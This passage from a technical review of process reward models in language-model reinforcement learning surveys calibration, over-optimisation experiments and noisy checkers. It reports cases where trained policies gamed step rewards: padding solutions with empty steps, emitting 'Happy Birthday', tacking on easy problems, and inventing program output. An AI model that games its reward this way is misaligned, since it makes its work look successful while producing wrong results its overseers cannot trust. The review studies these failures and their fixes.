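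*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B overestimates success rates on solutions by six models. It used the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates after grouping similar predictions. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. Overestimates made up 97% of the squared error on AIME.

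Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models. Their MATH500 results fit this conclusion, since the smallest Llama model had the largest gap. On AIME, however, the gap was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems of the six models. One possible reason is that models derived from R1 write long solutions with frequent self-checks, which may differ from the PRM's training data.

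A PRM harms GRPO training when it overrates some outputs in a group more than others. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so any amount the PRM adds equally to every output for a question cancels out. Average calibration figures do not show how often the PRM overrates outputs unevenly.

Recalibration can remove much of the overestimate. Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer to predict low, middle and high estimates of the success rate, which cut the gap for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses optimal transport, which maps one probability distribution onto another, so that a low estimate can never exceed a high one. This method improved calibration further for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably. Both methods learn from fresh continuations, so a developer would probably have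 to repeat the calibration as the policy changed.

### Step models that report their own uncertainty

An ordinary PRM gives the same score of 0.75 to a step it has good grounds to judge and to one it can barely assess. BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced in May 2026, outputs a predicted success rate μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

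√(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

At μ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.22 for κ = 3 and 0.06 for κ = 47. BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations, whereas an ordinary PRM is trained as if 12/16 were the exact success probability. An extra penalty discourages high certainty when μ is far from the observed share.

BetaPRM and an ordinary PRM each picked the best of 16 answers to visual mathematics questions, with BetaPRM deducting points for uncertain steps. BetaPRM's picks were right more often by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Stopping early when one answer was reliably ahead saved up to 33.57% of the generated tokens. Yet BetaPRM was hardly better at detecting wrong steps, with an F1 between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher than the ordinary PRM's. The benefit came from identifying which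 scores to discount, since the scores themselves contained about as many errors as the ordinary PRM's.

BetaPRM's uncertainty estimate also doesn't account for the mismatch between policies. In October 2026, Qiao and colleagues addressed both omissions with BayesianPRM, which has several scoring heads on one language model. A small network estimates which heads are most reliable for each step, and a second adjustment shifts weight towards the lower scores. For example, if two equally reliable heads give 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, but a moderate adjustment might lower the combined score to 0.6.

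Across four visual benchmarks, BayesianPRM had an average calibration error of 0.186, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary PRM and 0.286 for BetaPRM. When choosing among 16 answers, BayesianPRM reached 56.5% accuracy, BetaPRM 55.7% and the ordinary PRM 55.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 54.3%. The differences between the PRMs are small, since results on individual benchmarks varied by about 0.5 to 1.5 points between training seeds.

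Nearly all the evidence that cleaner labels and uncertainty estimates help comes from error detection or from choosing among finished answers. Xie and colleagues note that they did not extend their tests to reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.8, however flawed the scores are, while training without a KL penalty has no such limit. Choosing also does not update the model that writes the answers.

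## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Over-optimisation is hard to see in ordinary training because developers track the score that the policy maximises and only occasionally measure what they want. In some experiments, researchers avoid this problem by treating a large reward model as the true reward and training the policy on a smaller model that imitates it, or by taking a task with exact answers and deliberately adding errors to the checker. They can then compare the proxy reward with the true reward throughout training.

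These experiments mostly give one reward per answer. They vary the amount of optimisation or the kind and rate of error, but not the weight of a step-level reward, so their results apply to that weight partly by analogy.

### A large model in place of human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the first design in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised a language model against each proxy. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

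One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes and swirling air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold score on this one recovered to 0.55 with 30,000 answers. The curves are smooth when averaged over many questions.

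Two formulas fit those curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Choosing the best of n answers: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

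Under the second formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is gone by a divergence of 55. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a divergence of 20. The policy can reach almost three times the KL divergence before the gold reward starts to fall, but the peak reward is only about a third higher.

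Larger proxies helped. In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as proxy size increased, while a single value of α fitted all the proxies. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to it. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

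A KL penalty did not improve the best gold reward for a given divergence. It stopped the policy from moving further, which had the same effect as ending training early. According to the paper, this finding may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error in the proxy could not have caused the fall in gold reward. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart.

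Researchers soon tried replacing the single proxy with an ensemble of reward models, using either the average or the lowest of their scores. The model being trained can then exploit an error only if enough of the reward models share it. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, reports in its title that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) summarises a more recent study, which found that nine frontier models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has equally correlated errors, the correlation is about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 votes.

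### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in their study of reward optimisation, revised in September 2026. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. At a small K, the limit depends on how far the policy may move. Once K exceeds the logarithm, it depends on the data, and further optimisation cannot raise it.

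Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion tested how the best gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons. It grew roughly in line with √(ln M) between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That function rises by only 40% over this range, while the amount of data grows 500-fold. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels always matched the gold model's ranking, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped at random. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain.

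The new formula doesn't replace the older curves, because it gives a ceiling but doesn't describe a decline. The experiments also trained no policy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed set of 8,192 per prompt, so they could not produce the new kinds of text that a policy would discover in training.

### Adding errors to an exact checker

Gold models can be wrong about what people want. Arithmetic tasks avoid this problem because a program can compute the right answer, and researchers can choose exactly which errors to add to the checker. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects.

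Random errors have a simple effect on average. If the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, right answers earn 1 − m on average and wrong answers earn f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − m

Training still favours right answers as long as J is positive, but the signal is weaker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. The formula is not reliable for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training length and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

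In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies for three of the conditions.

| Checker | Effect on true accuracy | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | steady improvement | 85.6 |
| Errs at random | slower improvement, usually to a similar level | – |
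| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | slower improvement to a similar level | – |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | stalls early | – |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stalls early | 64.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapses | 0.6 |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every output earned the full reward, and the policy had nothing further to learn from. When the word was "python", the policy replaced its usual solution with something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

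False negatives did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that switched to Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers written in English. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the policy produces more of the false positives it can learn to trigger and fewer of the false negatives it can learn to avoid.

The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Training could collapse even when the checker made very few false positives at the start, because the policy then produced the wrongly rewarded pattern far more often. In another comparison, a checker whose errors lay unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. When a checker accepts near misses on both sides, the exact answer is still the safest target, but when it accepts them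 on only one side, the policy is presumably accepted more often if it aims toward that side.

A pattern also has to be rewarding and common enough for training to learn it. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy tracked the product of how much the pattern raised an output's advantage and how often it appeared at first. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Some real false positives also never spread. In a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, these gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed held-out accuracy.

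### False positives and errors tied to the policy

Some methods compute the reward from the policy's own answers, for example by treating its most common answer to a question as correct. Errors in the reward then depend on which answers the policy already tends to give. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tried to separate the effect of this dependence from the effects of the number and direction of the errors. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, starting from correct rewards and adding errors of each kind.

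When total error was held constant, final accuracy rose as false negatives replaced false positives. Tan and colleagues also state, without giving figures, that errors tied to the policy's predictions did substantially more damage than independent errors of the same total size. But a reward tied to the policy also strengthened correct updates whenever the most common answer was right, so the dependence is harmful mainly when the policy is confidently wrong.

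They then trained with majority voting and used the known answers to correct some of the errors as they occurred.

| Errors corrected during training | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6 |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4 |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1 |
| All false positives | 96.0 |
| All false negatives | 74.8 |

The false positives outnumbered the false negatives, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that false positives are worse. Majority voting makes errors only when the most common answer is wrong. Every copy of that answer is then a false positive, and the right answers, which are fewer, are false negatives. Correcting all the false negatives had about the same effect as correcting 30% of the false positives. If false positives were a little over three times as common, a single error of either kind would have done equal harm.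 The earlier comparison avoids this problem because it held the total constant.

The 96.0% arises because the remaining false negatives cannot push the policy in the wrong direction. Once the false positives are gone, a group with a wrong majority earns no reward and drops out of training, and the rewards in all other groups are exact.

### Wrong answers in the training data

A checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined the data behind one of the results that had led some researchers to conclude that such errors matter little. In those results, models improved even when trained entirely on wrong answers. The supposedly wrong answers in the re-examined data came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 16.4% of them were right or too doubtful to keep.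 Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original comparison had missed matches between answers in different formats.

After removing these cases, Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The average gap across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the answers were wrong, none of five modified training algorithms consistently did better than ordinary GRPO.

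These errors were wrong answers that the model had already tended to give, so it could earn reward by repeating its old mistakes. As a result, its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. The damage was clearest when the model had several attempts at a problem, because it then solved fewer problems than before training.

Real labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 database questions from the BIRD data set. Models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected data.

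Much of the disagreement about noise comes from comparing different kinds of error. If J is positive, randomly flipping rewards still leaves right answers with a higher average reward than wrong ones. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time and never rewards the right answer.

### Judge accuracy is a rough guide

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers, and their main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than its rate. They also report an apparent threshold in judge accuracy. Language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

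The accuracies come from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a judge compares 2,000 answers, half of them correct, with reference answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% and Qwen3-4B scored 92.0%. If there is a real threshold, it could lie anywhere between these two figures.

If the weaker judge's errors had been random, the policy should still have improved, only more slowly, because the judge's J was 0.62. (On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is 2 × accuracy − 1.) More likely, the policy learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, or the judge was much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark. A large drop in accuracy is plausible, since on a harder set, made of answers about which strong models disagreed, Qwen3-1.7B scored 51.5% and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%.

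A checker can also be useful despite low accuracy. The rule-based program math-verify scored only 67.0% on the standard set and about 52% on text answers, where rejecting everything would have scored nearly as well. Zhu and Kang still used it for their successful runs on correct answers. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, and the runs used only mathematics, where the program is more accurate. The average accuracy of a process reward model also doesn't show which errors it makes.

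### Random rewards that raised scores

Random rewards can help a model, which is surprising given how harmful false rewards can be. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in the same study, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release.

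One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in a round of updates. If the limit is a 20% rise, a token with a probability of 0.01 cannot go above 0.012 in that round, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which suits these problems, so strengthening that habit could raise its score.

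Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that random rewards brought no improvement on newly generated arithmetic, as this explanation predicts. But the model may also have had no useful habit for training to strengthen on those problems.

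*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its own training data do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper attributes the gains to the model's strength and also finds them in models outside the Qwen family.

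A later experiment suggests that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the training inputs were strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and coin tosses set the rewards. An OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The paper reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since the inputs contained no problems to solve, training must have drawn out abilities the models already had.

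The same effect may explain why the models that Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers still beat the untrained model on a single attempt. Right answers never earned a reward during that training, so J was negative and accuracy should have fallen. Rewarding the answer format alone worked at least as well, so the gain probably came from learning the format. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random integers, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Random reference answers are much worse than random rewards because they almost never reward a right answer.

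These results show that a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that the reward was informative. They don't show that reward accuracy is unimportant. This matters for the sweep of increasing weights by Zou and colleagues, which used a Qwen2.5 model and included MATH500. An extra run with the step scores shuffled among the outputs would show how much of the gain came from the scores.

### What applies to step rewards

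The contrast between random and learnable errors is the result that carries over most directly to step-level rewards, because it does not depend on whether a score describes a whole answer or one step.

In the arithmetic experiment, "Certainly" stopped progress because right and wrong answers ended up with the same reward. If training also included an exact outcome reward and only the step model favoured the word, right answers would still earn one point more, so the policy could use the word and keep improving.

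A trigger that makes right answers less likely, such as "python", is more dangerous, and its effect depends on the weight w. Suppose steps score 1 with the trigger and 0.5 without it. If the developer averages the step scores, a right answer without the trigger gets 1 + 0.5w and a wrong answer with it gets w, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward only when w is above 2. If the developer sums the scores over ten steps, the rewards are 1 + 5w and 10w, and the wrong answer gets more when w is above 0.2. A step model can reward the trigger at every step, while a checker that gives one reward per answer can reward it only once.

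Even a low weight does not fully protect the policy. A trigger could still spread through the hardest questions, where whole groups of answers are wrong and so only the step model provides a signal.

The gold-reward curves are a looser analogy because they describe a policy trained on the proxy alone, like a run with w = 1 in the shared form, and plot reward against distance from the starting policy. A higher process weight probably moves the policy further in the direction the step model rewards, but no formula converts w into that distance, and the outcome reward discourages errors that lead to wrong answers. The curves do fit the earlier prediction that a more accurate step model allows a higher weight. Sweeps over w with step models of several sizes could test this prediction.

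In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on adding an imperfect second signal to a reward. They trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward used keywords to compare the answer with a reference, and another added a keyword check for visual evidence. In the smallest model, the extra check raised the share of outputs that exploited the reward from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. On questions about charts, where a capable model checked the evidence instead, the extra signal reduced exploitation. Another model judged what counted as exploitation, so the true reward was not strictly known.

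*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to play a video game with extra intermediate rewards for following written instructions. The agent's policy was not a language model. The extra rewards still helped even with substantial random noise added during training to the learned score used to compute them. This was a mild test because the errors were random and the rewards came from a potential, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.

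None of the error-injection studies that Gupta and Joshi tabulate corrupts step scores, and Zhu and Kang leave process reward models to future work. Arithmetic would suit an experiment on corrupted step scores, because a program can check every intermediate result. Researchers could start with exact step scores, add either random errors or a learnable trigger, and repeat the training run with several weights on the step reward. If the explanations above are right, longer training should make up for the random errors, but the trigger should do more damage as the weight and the length of training increase.

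## Training runs that collapsed while the reward rose

Several teams have seen a policy exploit a step reward in ordinary training, without planting any error in the scorer. The exploit depended largely on how the team turned the step scores into a reward. Policies padded their solutions with empty steps when extra steps raised the reward, and shortened them to a single step or nothing when each added step risked lowering it.

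### Padding with empty steps

In an early case, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. (A different Gao wrote the 2022 study of gold reward models.) A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. Dividing both by 5 gives a process weight of w = 0.2, below the best setting in the retrieval sweep by Wang and colleagues. But the step scores were summed over the solution, so the effective weight was much higher. Six steps scoring 0.9 each earned 5.4 in total, more than the 5 for a correct answer.

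After one pass through the data, training with step scores had lowered accuracy on the MATH test set from 24.90% to 11.16%, despite a KL penalty. Training on the answer alone raised accuracy from 24.90% to 30.58%. The policy trained with step scores wrote more and more short steps. One solution opened with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and ended in steps made of a single word or an emoji. Its total reward was 146, and since no step can add more than 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

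Scoring errors explain only part of this. The PRM gave "Step nothing" a score of only 0.13, but even that adds to a sum. The high scores for the opening steps may not be errors either. Gao and colleagues labelled steps by the hard rule, under which a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and a model can easily reach the right answer after a step that does nothing.

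They report no run with a smaller weight, but a rough calculation shows how small it might have to be. Suppose the step scores total 140 for a padded wrong solution and 9.5 for a correct ten-step one. The correct solution earns more only if the weight w is below about 0.008, and this threshold falls with every step the policy adds to the wrong one. The KL penalty and the length limit also restrain padding, so a somewhat higher weight might be safe in practice.

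Gao and colleagues instead changed the step reward, in two ways. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step scoring 0.95 earns nothing and one scoring 0.13 loses 0.67, so padding can no longer raise the total.

The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the step rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so the four steps are credited with 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score, however many steps follow.

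Delta alone still gives the model a small incentive to delay the final step, because another intermediate step earns its score while the final step earns no process reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because no clipped score is above zero.

| Reward | Passes through the data | MATH accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 5 | 30.58 |
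| Answer + learned score for the whole solution | 5 | 30.57 |
| Answer + summed step scores | 1 | 11.16 |
| Answer + normalised step scores | 2 | 29.66 |
| Answer + normalised step scores | 5 | 12.36 |
| Answer + Clip | 5 | 30.30 |
| Answer + Delta | 5 | 30.68 |
| Answer + Clip and Delta | 5 | 31.44 |

Normalising the step scores only delayed the collapse. A developer who stopped after two passes would have seen a nearly normal result. The learned score for the whole solution did no harm, presumably because the policy can receive it only once per solution.

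Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but the PRM then added little accuracy. The difference between 31.44% and 30.58% is 43 of 5,000 test problems, from one run of each. Across six models, adding the repaired step reward to the answer reward changed MATH accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points. The gains were slightly larger, at 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token.

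### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame such collapses on summing and propose a method called PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead. Their PRM gives negative scores to bad steps. They show its scores for one wrong solution with three steps of planning and six of calculation:

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

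The step scores add up to +2.54, even though the solution is wrong. If each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later scores, the three planning steps receive +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every calculation step receives a negative number. Training then makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. In one later example, the policy listed seven trigonometric strategies for a problem and never worked out a value.

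Under the minimum rule, this solution has a value of −0.70. Every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.70, and the two steps after it get 0. Ten more planning steps at 0.97 would raise the sum from 2.54 to 12.24 but leave the minimum at −0.70. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so padding a solution can't increase its value. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives lower scores more weight.

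When step scores were summed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged around 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 before this training. *Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, shows that by update 300 the step reward had risen while the share of right answers had fallen to almost zero. With the minimum rule and no checked answers, the best saved checkpoint averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a policy trained only on checked answers.

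Summing does not always cause a collapse. The runs that failed had checked answers for either none or a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. *Logs of PURE* records stable training under both the sum and the minimum when all 8,000 problems had checked answers, with averages of 51.2 and 50.9 respectively. Gao and colleagues also checked every answer, but their training collapsed. One likely reason is that their PRM never gave a negative score, so even the worst extra step added to the reward.

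The minimum rule did not stop the exploitation either. When the PRM supplied the whole reward, the policy began to exploit it around update 270, writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the solution up to that step, so it cannot detect that the solution ends there and gives a harmless remark a high score. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

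Using checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the team's best average score, 53.3. The policy trained only on checked answers scored five points lower, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, of which the first policy solved 33 and the second solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the first averaged 46.0 and the second 45.3. The evidence that a few checked answers stabilise training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the final model.

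Their PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, while the Qwen team's PRM of the same size scored 73.5. Training might have taken longer to collapse with a better PRM, but these runs do not test that.

### A run with doubled process rewards

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, the closest any of these teams came to testing an excessive weight. Doubling raised w from 1 to 2 on the 10% of problems that had checked answers, while the rest had no outcome reward at either setting. Training went well for about 360 updates and collapsed at update 365.

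The researchers trace the collapse to the answer checker. Wrong solutions had been long and repetitive for some time without doing harm. At update 361, the checker began to accept solutions that were highly repetitive or cut off at the length limit, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself almost everywhere. Rewards dropped along with accuracy, whereas a policy exploiting the PRM would normally keep earning more reward from it.

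The PRM itself probably also contributed to the collapse. Each update used 64 questions, of which only about six had checked answers, while the PRM scored the solutions to all 64. It did not penalise the repetition, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of repetitive text in its training data. They do not show a matching run at the normal weight, so the collapse might have happened even without the doubling.

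### Splitting steps, merging them and changing the question

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a PRM that writes a judgement of every step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using these judgements as the reward, without checked answers. One version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct.

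Under this reward, the policy split its work into ever smaller steps. It correctly solved one number-base problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with separate steps for remarks such as "this simplifies to b + 7". Splitting correct steps raises the reward because wrong steps then make up a smaller share of the total. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.8, but if the policy splits the four correct steps into nineteen, the share rises to 0.95. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four designs in the paper.

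Under another design, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution into one step. This design divides each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution, then normalises the results across all the steps of the 16 solutions to a question. Suppose all 16 are correct, 15 of them have ten steps and one has a single step. Each step of a long solution earns 0.1, and the single step earns 1. After normalisation and summing, the single-step solution receives +12.2, while the first step of a ten-step solution receives −0.8. Even with the design's weight of 0.2, the single-step solution still gets 2.4 from this term, more than the verdict would usually contribute. Rahman and colleagues countered both exploits with penalties based on the number of steps.

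A third exploit appeared when the reward was the verdict alone, without step scores. The policy answered the question incorrectly, then added an easy problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking times (the correct answer was 204), then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. With the step-judging PRMs, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

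A format rule fixed this by allowing exactly one answer and no text after it. With this rule, the policy trained with the best PRM averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on exact answer checks. A learned reward can therefore work well once the team has found and closed its gaps, at least in a run of this length.

An invented example shows the pull towards more or fewer steps. The PRM scores the five steps of a correct solution at 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, wrongly marking down the third. It also scores empty steps at 0.9.

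| How the step scores are combined | Full solution | With five empty steps added | Stopping after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Clip with η = 0.8, summed | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The sum gives a higher reward for padding a solution, and the other three rules give a higher reward for stopping before the solution is finished. Under those three rules, adding an outcome reward of 1 would make the full solution score higher than the unfinished one, because only the full solution contains the answer. Under the minimum rule, for example, the full solution would score 1.2 and the unfinished one 0.9. Under the sum, the padded solution would still score 4.5 more than the unpadded one, because both are correct and would receive the outcome reward.

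### Agents told to maximise the reward

In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt tells a model to pursue a process reward, without training it on that reward. Eight language models acted as agents, building predictive models from tables of data. Rule-based checks of planning and code made up 45% of the reward, and predictive performance the rest. They measured final quality separately on hidden test data, on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference model.

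In two sets of 480 attempts, the prompt told the agents to maximise the reward. The reward rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while hidden-test quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039 from 0.754. A stronger prompt told agents to treat the reward as the only goal and deliberately leave the task unsolved. Both measures fell, by 0.027 and 0.083.

These agents were much worse at exploiting a reward than the trained policies. Each had at most eight actions and never saw the exact checks. In the PURE run with summed scores, the policy had produced 12,800 scored solutions by the time it collapsed, and every update reinforced whatever had scored well. Evidently, a model can learn to exploit a reward through training without being able to work out the scoring rules for itself.

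Tsymbalov and colleagues also compared fifteen sets of reward weights and found no clear differences in quality. This has little bearing on the process weight in training, because the agents were not updated on the reward and the weights could affect them only through the feedback they saw. With 120 attempts per setting, the comparison could also have missed differences of up to about 0.05.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding step rewards

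DeepSeek's researchers had used step scores from a learned model in *DeepSeekMath*, but decided against them for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that they had seen policies exploit learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, whether the models scored steps or outcomes. Retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the R1 report also cites the difficulty of defining a single step in general reasoning and of judging whether an intermediate step is correct. The report also states that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

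The length of the training makes this caution easier to understand. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned only by reinforcement learning, for 10,400 updates with 512 outputs each. The PURE policy trained with a PRM alone also used 512 outputs per update, and it was exploiting the PRM after about 270 updates. The two runs differ in many other ways, but a PRM that resists exploitation for a few hundred updates may be of little use in a run almost forty times as long.

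DeepSeek used learned reward models for R1's answers to general requests, where no program can check the result. It limited that part of the reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on it could lead the model to exploit it. Training on a learned reward for fewer steps is an alternative to lowering its weight.

The published cases don't justify the word "inevitably". Most come from papers that propose a fix, and those papers need a failure to demonstrate it on. A team whose PRM caused no trouble has less reason to write about it, and a team that gave up on PRMs may never publish its failed runs. The cases show that exploitation can happen, and happen quickly, but we can't use them to estimate how often a typical run fails.

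### Warning signs in training logs

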